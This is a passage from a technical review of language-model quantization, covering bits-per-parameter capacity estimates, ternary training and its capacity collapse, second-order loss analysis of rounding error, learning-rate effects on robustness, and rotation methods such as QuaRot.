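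If a model gives every combination of attributes the same probability, its loss p₂ is the natural logarithm of S₀, and the second term is zero. If it always gives the right combination a probability of one, p₂ is zero and the term is 47.6 bits. Partial knowledge also counts, so narrowing a birth month from twelve options to two adds log₂ 6, or 2.6 bits.

Names contribute fewer bits, because no model can predict which person the next biography will describe. The best it can do is spread its probability evenly over the N names it has seen, which gives log₂(N₀/N) bits per person. With a million people, that is 7.3 bits each. A model that learned everything about these people would store 54.9 million bits, so if it had 27.5 million parameters, its capacity would be 2 bits per parameter.

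The formula gives a lower limit on the information in the weights. If a model's weights could take only 2^B settings, training could produce at most 2^B different models, too few to reproduce every dataset if more than 2^B were possible. A model with 8-bit weights therefore cannot store more than 8 bits per parameter.

### Two estimates of capacity

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with between 1 million and 500 million parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model stored more than 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. A model's depth and width made little difference to its capacity. Many researchers had thought that the feed-forward blocks stored most of the facts, but removing them did not reduce capacity at 1,000 presentations.

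The models could also use what they had stored. After further training on questions about half the people, they could answer questions about the other half, though models filled to capacity were slightly less accurate.

Allen-Zhu and Li then rounded the trained models' weights with GPTQ. Going from 16 bits to 8 had almost no effect on capacity, even in models that held 2 bits per parameter. Going to 4 bits reduced capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter.

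Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings instead of facts. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and the string 704. A model that has memorized part of a string gives it a higher probability than chance, so the model's predictions can be used to encode the string in fewer bits. If the encoding takes 300 bits, the model has stored the other 404. As more strings were added, the total stored by each model rose and then levelled off at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter.

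Repeating the experiment with 32-bit instead of 16-bit training raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. This is probably the best evidence for spare precision, because the extra bits were available throughout training.

The two estimates differ partly because the biography formula counts only names and six attributes, whereas the string method counts every token. Paudel and Sheshappanavar applied both methods to models trained on biographies. A 16-bit model with 27 million parameters stored 1.7 bits per parameter by the formula and at least 3.0 by a version of Morris's string method. They attribute the difference to information about individual people that the six attributes leave out, but they have not identified that information.

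Training length may account for some of the rest. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, used random strings to measure how much a model with 2.2 million parameters stored. They found 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps, with 2,048 strings per step. Their largest 8-layer model, with 6.9 million parameters, would be full after about 36,000 strings, each of which would appear more than 50,000 times in training.

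Both methods measure small models on artificial data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 released models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, on about 1,300 factual questions, many of them obscure. Scores rose with the logarithm of the parameter count, which explained 91% of the variation in scores, and newer models did no measurably better than older ones of the same size. This evidence is indirect because Li did not count bits, but it is what one would expect if each parameter can hold only a limited amount of factual knowledge.

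### The arithmetic for 8 billion parameters

A model with 8 billion parameters, filled to its capacity of 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, holds 16 to 29 gigabits of learned information. At 16 bits per weight, its file is 128 gigabits. The table leaves out the scale factors stored with rounded weights.

| Bits per weight | Size of file (gigabits) | Share needed for 16 gigabits | Share needed for 29 gigabits |
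|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 128 | 13% | 23% |
| 8 | 64 | 25% | 45% |
| 4 | 32 | 50% | 90% |
| 3 | 24 | 67% | 120% |
| 2 | 16 | 100% | 180% |

A 4-bit file has room for either amount, a 3-bit file has room only for the smaller, and a 2-bit file has no room to spare even with the smaller. This agrees well with the test results for 8-billion-parameter models, but the match may be misleading. In experiments by Sukthanker and colleagues, three models fell to guessing level at 2 bits when each weight was rounded separately, but kept most of their scores with a codebook at 2.3 bits. The extra 0.3 bits is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

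Real models may also store far less than they could. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when seven-eighths of the training text consisted of biographies too rare to learn, and the model saw each useful fact 100 times, its capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Web text contains a lot of such material. But a real model must also store grammar, style and methods of reasoning, which the biography formula does not count. The range of 16 to 29 gigabits is therefore an estimate of what an 8-billion-parameter model could hold, and Llama-3.1-8B may hold more or less than that in facts and skills combined.

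### Why spare room does not make rounding safe

Suppose we use a 16-bit number, between 0 and 65,535, to record which of four cities someone was born in. We could assign the cities the numbers 0, 16,384, 32,768 and 49,152. Or we could use the remainder after dividing by 4, so that 40,000 means the first city and 40,001 the second. Both codes store 2 bits and leave 14 unused.

If we round the number to the nearest multiple of 4,096, which leaves 16 possible values, the first code survives intact. The second code needs the same number of bits but is lost completely, because every multiple of 4,096 leaves a remainder of zero.

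A capacity estimate does not distinguish these cases. It shows that some 4-bit file could hold what a model has learned, but not that we can produce that file by moving each weight to a nearby grid point. The problem is harder in a real network than in this example, because a fact usually depends on many weights and their rounding errors combine.

Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored about 2 bits per parameter. Although 4-bit weights have room for twice that, rounding to 4 bits destroyed more than half of what the models had stored. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) found a larger loss in *Linger and Lose*. Quantizing their 27-million-parameter model to 4 bits with GPTQ cut what it stored from about 1.7 bits per parameter to 0.14. But a model of the same size trained with 4-bit weights from the start stored 1.0 bits per parameter, so 4-bit weights can hold at least seven times as much as GPTQ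 left.

The two GPTQ results, 0.7 and 0.14, differ widely, and the experiments used different software and mostly different model sizes, so neither figure is a reliable guide to other models. Both come from models filled to capacity with random facts. Llama-3.1-8B lost only about one point on standard tests at 4 bits, possibly because it is less full or because those tests require little information that is hard to store. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) uses the same capacity figures to interpret the loss of rare word meanings in small quantized models.

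Allen-Zhu and Li also mention that removing the last layer from models that were close to full could destroy much more than that layer's proportional share of the knowledge. They give no figures, but the observation fits the earlier distinction between rounding weights and deleting them.

### Training with three-valued weights

If the content fits into a few bits but rounding after training doesn't preserve it, training at low precision might work better. *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024) introduced BitNet b1.58, a ternary model, meaning that each weight is −1, 0 or 1, times a shared scale. Choosing among three values takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits.

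BitNet sets the scale to the average absolute value of the weights. For the weights (0.4, −0.8, 1.1, 0.1), the average is 0.6. Dividing by it gives (0.67, −1.33, 1.83, 0.17). Reducing anything above 1 to 1 and rounding gives (1, −1, 1, 0). The model then computes with (0.6, −0.6, 0.6, 0).

Such a model is hard to train directly, because a small change to a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same. The program therefore keeps a more precise copy of every weight. It runs the model with the rounded weights, calculates how they should change, and applies the changes to the precise copy. Small changes build up there until a weight rounds to a different value. After training, only the rounded weights are needed.

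Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report*, trained a ternary model with 2 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens. They compared it with Qwen2.5-1.5B at 16 bits and with the same Qwen model rounded to 4 bits using GPTQ.

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B, 16 bits | Qwen2.5-1.5B, 4 bits | BitNet, ternary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, without embeddings | 2.6 GB | 0.7 GB | 0.4 GB |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 60.3 | 58.1 | 53.2 |
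| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 38.4 | – | 33.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.8 | 50.6 | 58.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 50.1 | 47.8 | 53.5 |
| Average of all tests | 55.2 | – | 54.2 |

BitNet did better than the 16-bit Qwen model on GSM8K and IFEval, but worse on the two tests that depend most on stored knowledge. This could be because ternary weights have enough room for skills but not for facts. However, BitNet also scored well below Qwen on another mathematics test, MATH-500 (43.4 against 53.0). Qwen was also trained on more than four times as much text. MiniCPM-2B, a 16-bit model trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, scored about the same as BitNet on TriviaQA (34.1) and MMLU (51.8). We cannot tell from these scores whether BitNet's weights or its training text held it back.

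The benefit of training at low precision is clearer. Ma and colleagues also tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that other developers had converted to ternary weights after ordinary training. Although it has four times as many parameters as BitNet, it averaged 49.8 on eleven tests, compared with BitNet's 60.7.

Later ternary and 1-bit models suggest that low precision reduces how much a model can memorize. *TernaryLM* (2026) compares a ternary model with 132 million parameters to an otherwise identical 32-bit version. The 32-bit model's perplexity was 3.5 times as high on new text as on its training text, while the ternary model's was only 5% higher. The ternary model had apparently memorized much less of its training text.

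*pQuant* (2026) reports that 1-bit training makes all weights about equally important, which limits what the model can express. In ordinary models, a few weights matter far more than the rest, as Apple's work on super weights shows. To address the limitation, *pQuant* keeps a small set of weights at higher precision.

BitNet is evidence that a model can be useful with less than 2 bits per weight. But it uses quantization-aware training, so we can infer little from it about how ordinary 16-bit models use their precision.

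### How much ternary models store

Paudel and Sheshappanavar used the biographies to measure how much ternary models learn. They trained models with 2.5 to 50 million parameters at five precisions. In all the low-precision models, they kept the embedding matrix and the output head, the matrix that turns the last layer's result into a score for each possible token, at 4 bits. At every size, the biographies contained 2.25 bits per parameter, slightly more than a 16-bit model can hold. The table gives capacity as a percentage of that of a 16-bit model trained the same way.

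| Parameters | Capacity kept, 4-bit | Capacity kept, ternary | Perplexity of ternary model relative to 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 89% | 36% | 1.4 times |
| 10 million | 69% | 24% | 1.4 times |
| 25 million | 58% | 9% | 1.6 times |
| 50 million | 32% | 6% | 2.9 times |

Perplexity did not reflect most of the difference in capacity between the ternary and 16-bit models. At 25 million parameters, the ternary model had one eleventh of the 16-bit model's measured capacity, but its perplexity was only 1.6 times as high.

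A limit on what a ternary weight can hold would not produce this pattern. Every model should then have lost the same percentage, because the number of facts per parameter was the same at every size. The 25-million-parameter models also reached about 0.34 bits per parameter during training and then fell to about 0.15. Models of the same size with a third as many people to learn about reached 0.35 and stayed there.

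Paudel and Sheshappanavar traced the fall to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Their standard schedule lowered it smoothly from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁵. In the 25-million-parameter models, capacity collapsed when the rate was between 1 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, whether training presented each fact 1,000 or 4,000 times.

To find out whether the falling rate or the low rate caused the collapse, they took two models that had not collapsed and continued training copies of them at fixed rates. All eight copies held between 1 and 2 × 10⁻⁴ collapsed within 410 presentations. Copies held at 4 × 10⁻⁴ did not collapse within 500 presentations. Returning collapsed models to the original rate for 250 presentations did not restore their capacity.

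Paudel and Sheshappanavar shortened the time spent at dangerous learning rates from about 230 presentations to 23 by keeping the rate at its peak for 90% of training and lowering it quickly over the last 10%. At 25 million parameters, capacity in bits per parameter changed as follows.

| Precision | Rounded after training (GPTQ) | Trained at this precision, standard schedule | Trained at this precision, short cooldown |
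|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | – | 1.72 | 1.64 |
| 8 bits | 1.67 | 1.59 | 1.68 |
| 4 bits | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| 3 bits | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Ternary | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

With the new schedule, ternary models kept about a quarter of 16-bit capacity at 10, 25 and 50 million parameters, so this share no longer fell with size. The 4-bit model stored 0.31 learned bits per bit of weights, nearly three times as many as the 16-bit model. Training can evidently fit much more learned information into each bit of weights than it does at 16 bits.

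### What the collapsed models had lost

The collapse is less severe than it looks from the percentages. Paudel and Sheshappanavar examined the collapsed 25-million-parameter models token by token and found that they predicted names, birth cities, and the day and year of birth about as well as before. The whole loss was in the birth month, which no ternary model had learned in the first place.

Before the collapse, these models guessed the month at chance, which gives a loss of about 2.5. Afterwards they were wrong just as often but far more confident, and one had a loss of 9.1 on the month. The formula subtracts bits for this. For that model it subtracted 9.5 bits per person, more than the model had stored about all the other attributes together. The weights in the output head that produce the month had grown without limit, because training kept adjusting them for a value that the model never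 learned to predict.

Changes to the biographies confirmed this. Removing the month prevented the collapse, and so did making it predictable from the person's first name. Choosing the month from 200 possibilities instead of 12 also prevented the collapse. This gave the model more information to store about each person, which would have made the collapse worse if the cause were a shortage of room.

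The amount of knowledge the models lost is therefore uncertain, as Paudel and Sheshappanavar acknowledge. Their version of Morris's method shows no drop at 25 million parameters. Counting negative values for individual attributes as zero raises the share of 16-bit capacity that the ternary models keep from 9% to 13% at 25 million parameters and from 6% to 11% at 50 million.

The gap that remains after the schedule change is more robust, since all three ways of counting put ternary capacity at 22% to 25% of 16-bit capacity for these two sizes, but nobody has explained it. The ternary models store 0.41 bits per parameter, well below the theoretical maximum of 1.58, yet capacity also levelled off at about 0.4 under several other changes to the training. When Paudel and Sheshappanavar continued training a full 16-bit model with ternary weights, it lost about 90% of its facts within 25 presentations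 and ended near the same level. Ternary weights may be unable to hold more in practice, or this training method may be unable to find weights that would.

These models are also very small, and BitNet has 40 times as many parameters as the largest of them. Its developers trained it on a different schedule, with a sudden drop in the learning rate halfway through, and judged it by test scores, so we do not know whether a similar collapse occurred. Some of the results at 50 million parameters come from a single training run. The collapse also depends on how training signals pass through the rounding step, since two other methods avoided it under the standard schedule.

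Such findings can be fragile. *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026) re-examined still smaller ternary models, with 60,000 parameters, and found that an untuned learning rate or a poorly chosen comparison model could reverse a conclusion. Paudel and Sheshappanavar have not tested whether ordinary text contains values like the birth month, which appear constantly in training but which a model never learns to predict.

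## Second explanation: after training, small changes to the weights cost little

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss until further adjustment no longer helps much. At that point the loss is nearly flat around the weights, so a small change to them in any direction barely affects it. If rounding is a small enough change, it should do little harm, regardless of how much information the weights hold.

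This explanation fits the results well at 4 bits but poorly at 2 bits. It also does not explain why some models end training in flatter regions of the loss than others, and researchers disagree about the reason.

### The second-order approximation

Let w be all the model's weights written as one long vector, e the error that rounding adds to them, and L the loss. A Taylor expansion gives

L(w + e) = L(w) + g·e + ½ eᵀHe + higher-order terms

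Here g is the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how those slopes change as the weights change.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the first-order term g·e vanishes. The higher-order terms shrink at least as fast as the cube of the error, so we can drop them if the error is small enough. What remains is

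increase in loss ≈ ½ eᵀHe

Halving the error therefore cuts the increase in loss to a quarter. An error of 0.01 can change the loss by 0.01 on a slope of 1, but changes it by only 0.00005 at a minimum with a curvature of 1.

Curvature can differ enormously between directions. Suppose a model has two weights, and its loss has a curvature of 100 along the first and 0.01 along the second. An error of 0.1 in the first weight adds 0.5 to the loss, while the same error in the second adds 0.00005. Rounding usually spreads its error over all directions. If the errors are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², the expected increase in loss is ½σ² times the sum of all the curvatures, which is the trace of the Hessian. A model can therefore tolerate rounding even if the loss is sharply curved in a few directions, as long as it is nearly flat in most of the others.

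Real models are rarely exactly at a minimum, because developers stop training when the budget runs out. But if the rounding errors average to zero, so does g·e, and the argument still holds on average.

### From the error in each layer to perplexity

Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, turned this argument into a formula for whole models:

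perplexity after rounding ≈ original perplexity + Σ α_l t_l², summed over layers l

Here t_l² is the relative squared error of a layer's weights, as defined earlier, averaged over any randomness in the rounding. The constant α_l, which measures the layer's sensitivity, depends on the trained model but not on the rounding method, so two methods that produce the same squared error in every layer should do the same damage.

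The theorem assumes that the trained weights are at a local minimum of perplexity (unless the rounding errors average to zero) and that perplexity varies smoothly around them. It also assumes that different layers do not interact and that, within a layer, the curvature is about the same in every direction.

Taken literally, the third assumption cannot be true of every model, because deleting Llama-7B's super weight adds very little relative squared error but ruins the output. The formula can still work for ordinary rounding, because the effect of an error spread evenly over a layer depends only on the average curvature. To help spread the error evenly, Malinovskii and colleagues multiply the weights by a randomized Hadamard matrix, a kind of rotation, before rounding them.

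They tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B. Predicted and measured perplexity agreed closely above about 3 bits per weight and diverged below that. Even above 3 bits, the results depart slightly from the formula. With one version of their method, perplexity rose from 5.61 to 5.91 at 4.26 bits and to 7.11 at 3.25 bits. Measured from 5.61, the second increase is five times the first, while removing one bit only about quadruples the squared error of such a grid.

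The formula is accurate enough to help decide how many bits each layer should get. Malinovskii and colleagues estimated each layer's α by adding random noise to that layer alone, at 15 different strengths, and measuring the rise in perplexity. They then gave more bits to the sensitive layers and fewer to the rest. At the same average of 3.25 bits, this lowered perplexity from 7.11 to 6.36 and raised the MMLU score from 57.6% to 61.4%. The original model scored 65.4%. Measurements made with random noise were useful for choosing how to round the weights, which suggests that noise and rounding damage the model in similar ways.

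The theorem covers only weights. Training brings the average slope of the loss with respect to the weights close to zero, but it does nothing similar for activations or cached keys and values, which differ for every text. On a given text, the loss may slope steeply with respect to some activation. Errors in activations may still average out, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

### Why the argument can hold at 4 bits and fail at 2

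If a number is equally likely to lie anywhere between two grid points, its rounding error is spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2, where s is the step. The average squared error, or error power, is then s²/12. On the symmetric grid, s is the largest absolute value divided by 2^(b−1) − 1, so the relative squared error is

c² / (12 × (2^(b−1) − 1)²)

where c is the crest factor, the largest absolute value divided by the root mean square. Jokar (2026), in *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, describes this ratio as the wall between comfortable 8-bit quantization and the difficult 4-bit regime.

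Going from 4 bits to 3 reduces the divisor from 7 to 3, which multiplies the error power by (7/3)², or about 5.4. Going from 3 bits to 2 reduces the divisor from 3 to 1, which multiplies the error power by 9. Going from 4 bits to 2 therefore multiplies it by 49.

The table applies this to weights with a crest factor of 3. For Qwen3-8B-Base, it also estimates the increase in perplexity below 4 bits by scaling up the 4-bit increase in proportion to error power, and compares the estimates with what Zheng and colleagues measured using AWQ. The model's perplexity was 10.4 before rounding.

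| Bits | Step, relative to root mean square | Relative squared error | Error power relative to 4 bits | Calculated perplexity | Measured perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.43 | 1.5% | 1 | 11.2 (starting point) | 11.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 8.3% | 5.4 | 14.8 | 14.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 75% | 49 | 50 | 8.6 million |

The close match at 3 bits is partly luck. AWQ does more than round to the nearest point, and an asymmetric grid would give growth factors of 4.6 at 3 bits and 25 at 2 bits, instead of 5.4 and 49. No such adjustment could explain the result at 2 bits.

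A relative squared error of 75% is a large change. The error vector is then 87% as long as the weight vector, compared with 12% at 4 bits. The formula is inexact for such coarse steps. If the weights follow a normal distribution, 87% of them fall into the deadzone and become zero, and the true relative squared error is about 65%.

The terms that the approximation drops can also grow larger than the second-order term. The error at 2 bits has 49 times the power of the error at 4 bits, so it is seven times as large, and a fourth-order term grows by 7⁴, or 2,401. Suppose that at 4 bits the second-order term adds 0.02 to the loss and the fourth-order term adds 0.0005. At 2 bits they would add 0.98 and 1.2. The second-order formula would be accurate to within 3% at 4 bits but would miss more than half of the added loss at 2 bits. A later section covers whether the collapse at 2 bits is more of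 the same damage or a different kind of failure.

On the second-order view, the size of the error matters more than the number of bits. This may explain why Sukthanker and colleagues' codebook worked at about 2.3 bits per weight, which the capacity figures could not explain. According to Shannon's theory of compression, the lowest possible relative squared error for normally distributed numbers stored at b bits each is 4^(−b), or 4.1% at 2.3 bits. A codebook that came near this limit would change the weights less than simple 3-bit rounding does.

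*Quantization robustness from dense representations of sparse functions* (Tamamori, 2026) tested the quadratic rule in a memory network of 100 neurons storing 300 random patterns. Damage grew as the squared step size to the power 0.80, while the theory predicts a power of 1. This roughly supports the rule, but the network has little in common with a language model.

### More training data or a lower learning rate?

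In the second-order formula, differences between models come from curvature, but the formula does not explain where the curvature comes from. Two research groups have found that rounding does more harm to models trained on more text.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 models in all. They had between 30 and 220 million parameters and saw between 1.5 and 26 billion tokens. After rounding the 16-bit models with GPTQ, Kumar and colleagues fitted the increase in loss with

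increase = C × (D^γ₁ / N^γ₂) × e^(−b/γ₃)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters, b the number of bits per weight, and C and the three γ are fitted constants. Because γ₁ and γ₂ are similar, the damage depends mainly on the number of tokens per parameter. The formula accounted for 97% of the variation.

A common rule of thumb is that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a training budget, but developers often train small models on far more because small models are cheaper to run. Llama-3-8B was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter. In the smallest models that Kumar and colleagues trained, the damage from rounding eventually grew faster than the benefit of more text, so further training made the rounded model worse. They suggest that a model trained on more text packs more information into its weights, so changing them does more harm. This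 would link curvature to the first explanation.

Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, studied larger models without training any themselves. They took 20 checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, from the training of each of six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The latest had seen 206 billion tokens. They rounded the checkpoints to 2, 3 and 4 bits with GPTQ and obtained

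increase in loss = 0.017 × D^0.525 / (N^0.226 × b^5.50)

Doubling the training text multiplies the damage by 1.44, and doubling the model's size divides it by 1.17. According to the exponent for bits, damage grows 4.9 times from 4 bits to 3 and 9.3 times from 3 to 2, close to the growth in error power on the symmetric grid. The quadratic rule may therefore hold at lower bit widths in these lightly trained models than it did in Qwen3-8B-Base, although one exponent fitted to so many checkpoints is weak evidence.

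By this formula, 4-bit rounding should add 0.4 to the loss of a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 13 trillion tokens. The measured increase was only 0.11 for Llama-3.1-8B, whose perplexity rose from 5.61 to 6.24 when Malinovskii and colleagues rounded it to 4.02 bits with GPTQ. This comparison is rough and assumes that Llama-3.1-8B was trained on about as much text as Llama-3-8B, roughly 16 trillion tokens. Ouyang and colleagues also fitted a formula of the same shape to Llama and Qwen models, so the shape may be right even if the Pythia constants do not apply to other models.

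Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, argue that both groups mistook the effect of the learning rate for an effect of data. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and the common cosine schedule lowers it smoothly throughout. Later checkpoints therefore come after training on more text and have a lower learning rate, so comparing them with earlier ones cannot separate the two causes.

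A schedule like Paudel and Sheshappanavar's second one, with a constant learning rate and then a short cooldown, does separate them. The developers of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, used this schedule. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues rounded its checkpoints to 4 bits and found that the damage rose early in training, then stayed nearly level up to about 10 trillion tokens. By the formula from Pythia, the damage should have more than tripled between 1 and 10 trillion tokens. It rose sharply only when the learning rate fell.

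They also trained a model with 160 million parameters for up to 100 billion tokens and ran cooldowns from several points, starting at 12 billion tokens. Rounding did about the same damage after every cooldown, even though the amount of training text differed eightfold. When they repeated Kumar's experiment with the cosine schedule, damage again grew with data. With the constant schedule and a cooldown, it grew more slowly in a model with 70 million parameters and did not grow in one with 160 million.

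Next they changed the training settings while keeping the amount of text the same. A higher peak learning rate reduced the damage from rounding. Runs with peak rates of 0.001 and 0.003 reached similar losses before rounding, but the run with the higher rate degraded less at low precision. Stronger weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, also helped, though less. Averaging recent checkpoints from a run at a constant learning rate gave a worse model than a cooldown at 16 bits but a better one at 3 bits.

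These experiments are strong evidence that the learning rate matters more than the amount of data over the range tested. They do not rule out a separate effect of data, because damage still grew somewhat with data in the smaller model and rose slightly even while the learning rate was constant. The controlled runs are also tiny, and the evidence from large models comes from other developers' training runs, in which several things often changed at once. In SmolLM3's later training, for instance, a stage on long texts reduced the damage from 3-bit rounding and a stage on reasoning increased it.

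The learning rate may affect curvature by limiting how narrow a valley training can settle in. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, each step along a direction of curvature h multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, the weights overshoot by more each time and leave the valley. The highest curvature at which training can settle is therefore about 200 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 2,000 at 0.001. Developers train language models with more complicated methods, so these limits do not apply directly, but lowering the learning rate may similarly let a model settle into narrower valleys.

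Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues measured the curvature of their 160-million-parameter model using the trace of the Hessian. The trace stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly during each cooldown, along with the damage from rounding. In models trained at lower peak learning rates, the curvature was higher, and rounding raised the loss more even though it moved the weights a shorter distance. The second-order formula predicts this result when the higher curvature outweighs the smaller error. These measurements are correlations, so they do not prove that curvature causes the fragility.

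The comparison of learning rates also weakens the link that Kumar and colleagues proposed between fragility and stored information. Models trained on the same amount of text, with similar losses, can differ in how well they tolerate rounding. Tolerance of rounding is therefore a poor measure of how much information a model stores, unless these models store very different amounts despite predicting text about equally well.

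### How errors grow with depth

The linearity theorem adds up the damage from each layer separately, but each layer also passes its errors on to the next. If each of D layers adds an independent error of the same size and later layers pass it on unchanged, the squared errors add up and the total error grows as √D, so a network with four times as many layers would have twice the error.

Tarawneh (2026), in *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks*, tested this by adding random noise to the weights and activations of many networks. The noise level η is the ratio of the noise's size to the root mean square of the numbers it disturbs. For small η, the KL divergence between the original and disturbed predictions is about ½G²η², where G measures how strongly the network amplifies noise. This formula is again second-order, but unlike the linearity theorem, it also covers noise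 in the activations.

In small, plain networks, G² grew roughly in proportion to depth. Residual connections can prevent most of this growth. In networks that normalize the input to each block, as most current language models do, the residual stream grows in magnitude with depth, so each new block changes it by a smaller fraction. Block l's contribution to G² should then be roughly proportional to 1/l. Going from 12 to 48 layers would multiply the sum of these contributions by only 1.4, compared with 4 in a plain network. In the image classifiers that Tarawneh trained with this design, amplification hardly changed with depth.

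Tarawneh also tested nine released language models. The smallest GPT-2 model, with 12 layers, lost half its accuracy at predicting the next token when η reached 0.146. The largest, with 48 layers, withstood noise up to 0.301. Deeper GPT-2 models are also wider, so we cannot attribute the difference to depth alone. With a crest factor of 3, rounding to 4 bits gives a relative error of about 0.12, which is close to the smallest model's limit if the error affects activations as well as weights.

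The noise level at which a model lost half its accuracy was close to 1/G in all four GPT-2 models, so a measurement made with very little noise predicted the point of collapse. Among the Pythia models, however, the two smallest did not follow the second-order formula even when the noise was only 0.2%, and a third model withstood over three times as much noise as its G implied, for reasons Tarawneh could not explain. All nine models are old and have at most about 1.6 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how errors build up in current models.

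Errors from different layers can also cancel. Some rounding methods adjust each layer's weights before rounding them to try to correct errors from earlier layers. If an earlier error was offsetting the layer's own rounding error, correcting it would make the output worse.

*When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?* (Guo, 2026) proves that this correction never increases the average squared error in linear networks of any depth, provided that each layer's rounding error averages to zero whatever the earlier errors were and some technical conditions hold. For example, take two linear layers, each with a single weight of 1, an input of 1 and independent rounding errors with a variance of 0.01. The average squared error of the output is 0.0201 without correction and 0.0101 with full correction. The guarantee can fail in networks with ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers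 to zero, and on quantization grids with a limited range. Language models have nonlinear blocks and use grids with a limited range, so the guarantee may not hold for them.

Guo rounded two 8-billion-parameter models to 4 bits and corrected half of the inherited error at each layer. This gave better results than no correction in every test, which suggests that errors from earlier layers add to the damage in models of this size rather than simply cancelling. Guo notes that these models do not meet the conditions of the theorems, so the experiments do not test the theorems.

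## Third explanation: information lies in directions, not in single coordinates

The flat-loss explanation mostly concerns errors in weights, so it does little to explain why a model tolerates rounding in its activations or cache. A third explanation is that information lies along directions that run through many coordinates. A layer multiplies the whole vector by a matrix, which computes weighted sums over thousands of coordinates. If information is spread this way, small independent errors in the coordinates largely cancel in each sum.

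Many compression methods rotate a model's vectors before rounding them, and this often works very well. Part of that success comes from algebra that would hold equally for an untrained network, so the success doesn't prove this explanation.

### Rotating a model without changing its output

An orthogonal matrix Q satisfies QQᵀ = I. Multiplying a vector by Q changes its coordinates but not its length or its angle to other vectors. If a layer multiplies a vector x by a matrix W, we can rotate the vector and adjust the matrix to match:

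(xQ)(QᵀW) = x(QQᵀ)W = xW

To rotate the whole residual stream, we multiply every matrix that writes to it by Q on the right, including the table of starting token vectors, and every matrix that reads from it by Qᵀ on the left, including the output head. The stream is the sum of everything written to it, so its vector x becomes xQ at every depth. Each block undoes the rotation when it reads from the stream.

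RMSNorm sits between the stream and each block. Its first step, dividing by the root mean square, causes no difficulty, because rotation does not change a vector's length:

xQ / rms(xQ) = (x / rms(x)) Q

The second step multiplies each coordinate by its own learned weight α, and this does not generally give the same result after a rotation. With α = (1, 2), for example, the vector (1, 0) stays (1, 0). If we rotate it by 45 degrees, multiply by α and rotate back, we get (1.5, 0.5). The remedy is to move α into the next matrix before rotating:

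W ← Qᵀ diag(α) W

RMSNorm then only divides each vector by its root mean square, and the rotated model computes the same function as the original, apart from tiny errors in 16-bit arithmetic. SliceGPT, the pruning paper mentioned earlier, proves this property and calls it computational invariance.

Because computational invariance holds for any orthogonal Q, a developer can, after training, choose axes for the residual stream that suit the quantization grid. The invariance also holds for any weights, including random ones, so it is not evidence that training makes models robust.

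### QuaRot

*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses Hadamard matrices. In n dimensions, every entry of such a matrix is 1/√n or −1/√n, so each new coordinate is an equal mixture of all the old ones, apart from their signs. In two dimensions, the rows are (1, 1) and (1, −1), divided by √2.

For example, a vector of 4,096 numbers might have one outlier of 20 and a root mean square of 0.7 among the rest. With 4-bit quantization, the outlier makes the step 2.86. If the other values follow a normal distribution, 96% of them round to zero. A Hadamard rotation spreads the outlier over all 4,096 coordinates, so that it contributes 20/64, or 0.31, to the magnitude of each. The rotated values have a root mean square of 0.77, and the largest is typically about 3.8 times that. The step falls to about 0.42, and only 21% of the values round to zero.

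A rotation can also create an outlier. For example, the normalized 2×2 Hadamard matrix turns (1, 1) into (1.41, 0). QuaRot reduces this risk by including random sign flips in the rotation, which make a vector very unlikely to line up with one of the matrix's rows.

Rotating the residual stream costs nothing when the model runs, because the weights absorb the rotation in advance. Vectors inside the blocks need separate treatment:

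- The feed-forward block applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate, and a rotation cannot pass through that. QuaRot rotates the result afterwards, just before the block's last matrix, and builds the reverse rotation into that matrix.
- Value vectors pass only through weighted sums, so most of their rotation can go into the matrices on either side of attention.
- Keys and queries receive position information after the model computes them, which blocks the same trick. QuaRot rotates both while the model runs. Their dot product stays the same, since (qH)·(kH) = q·k.

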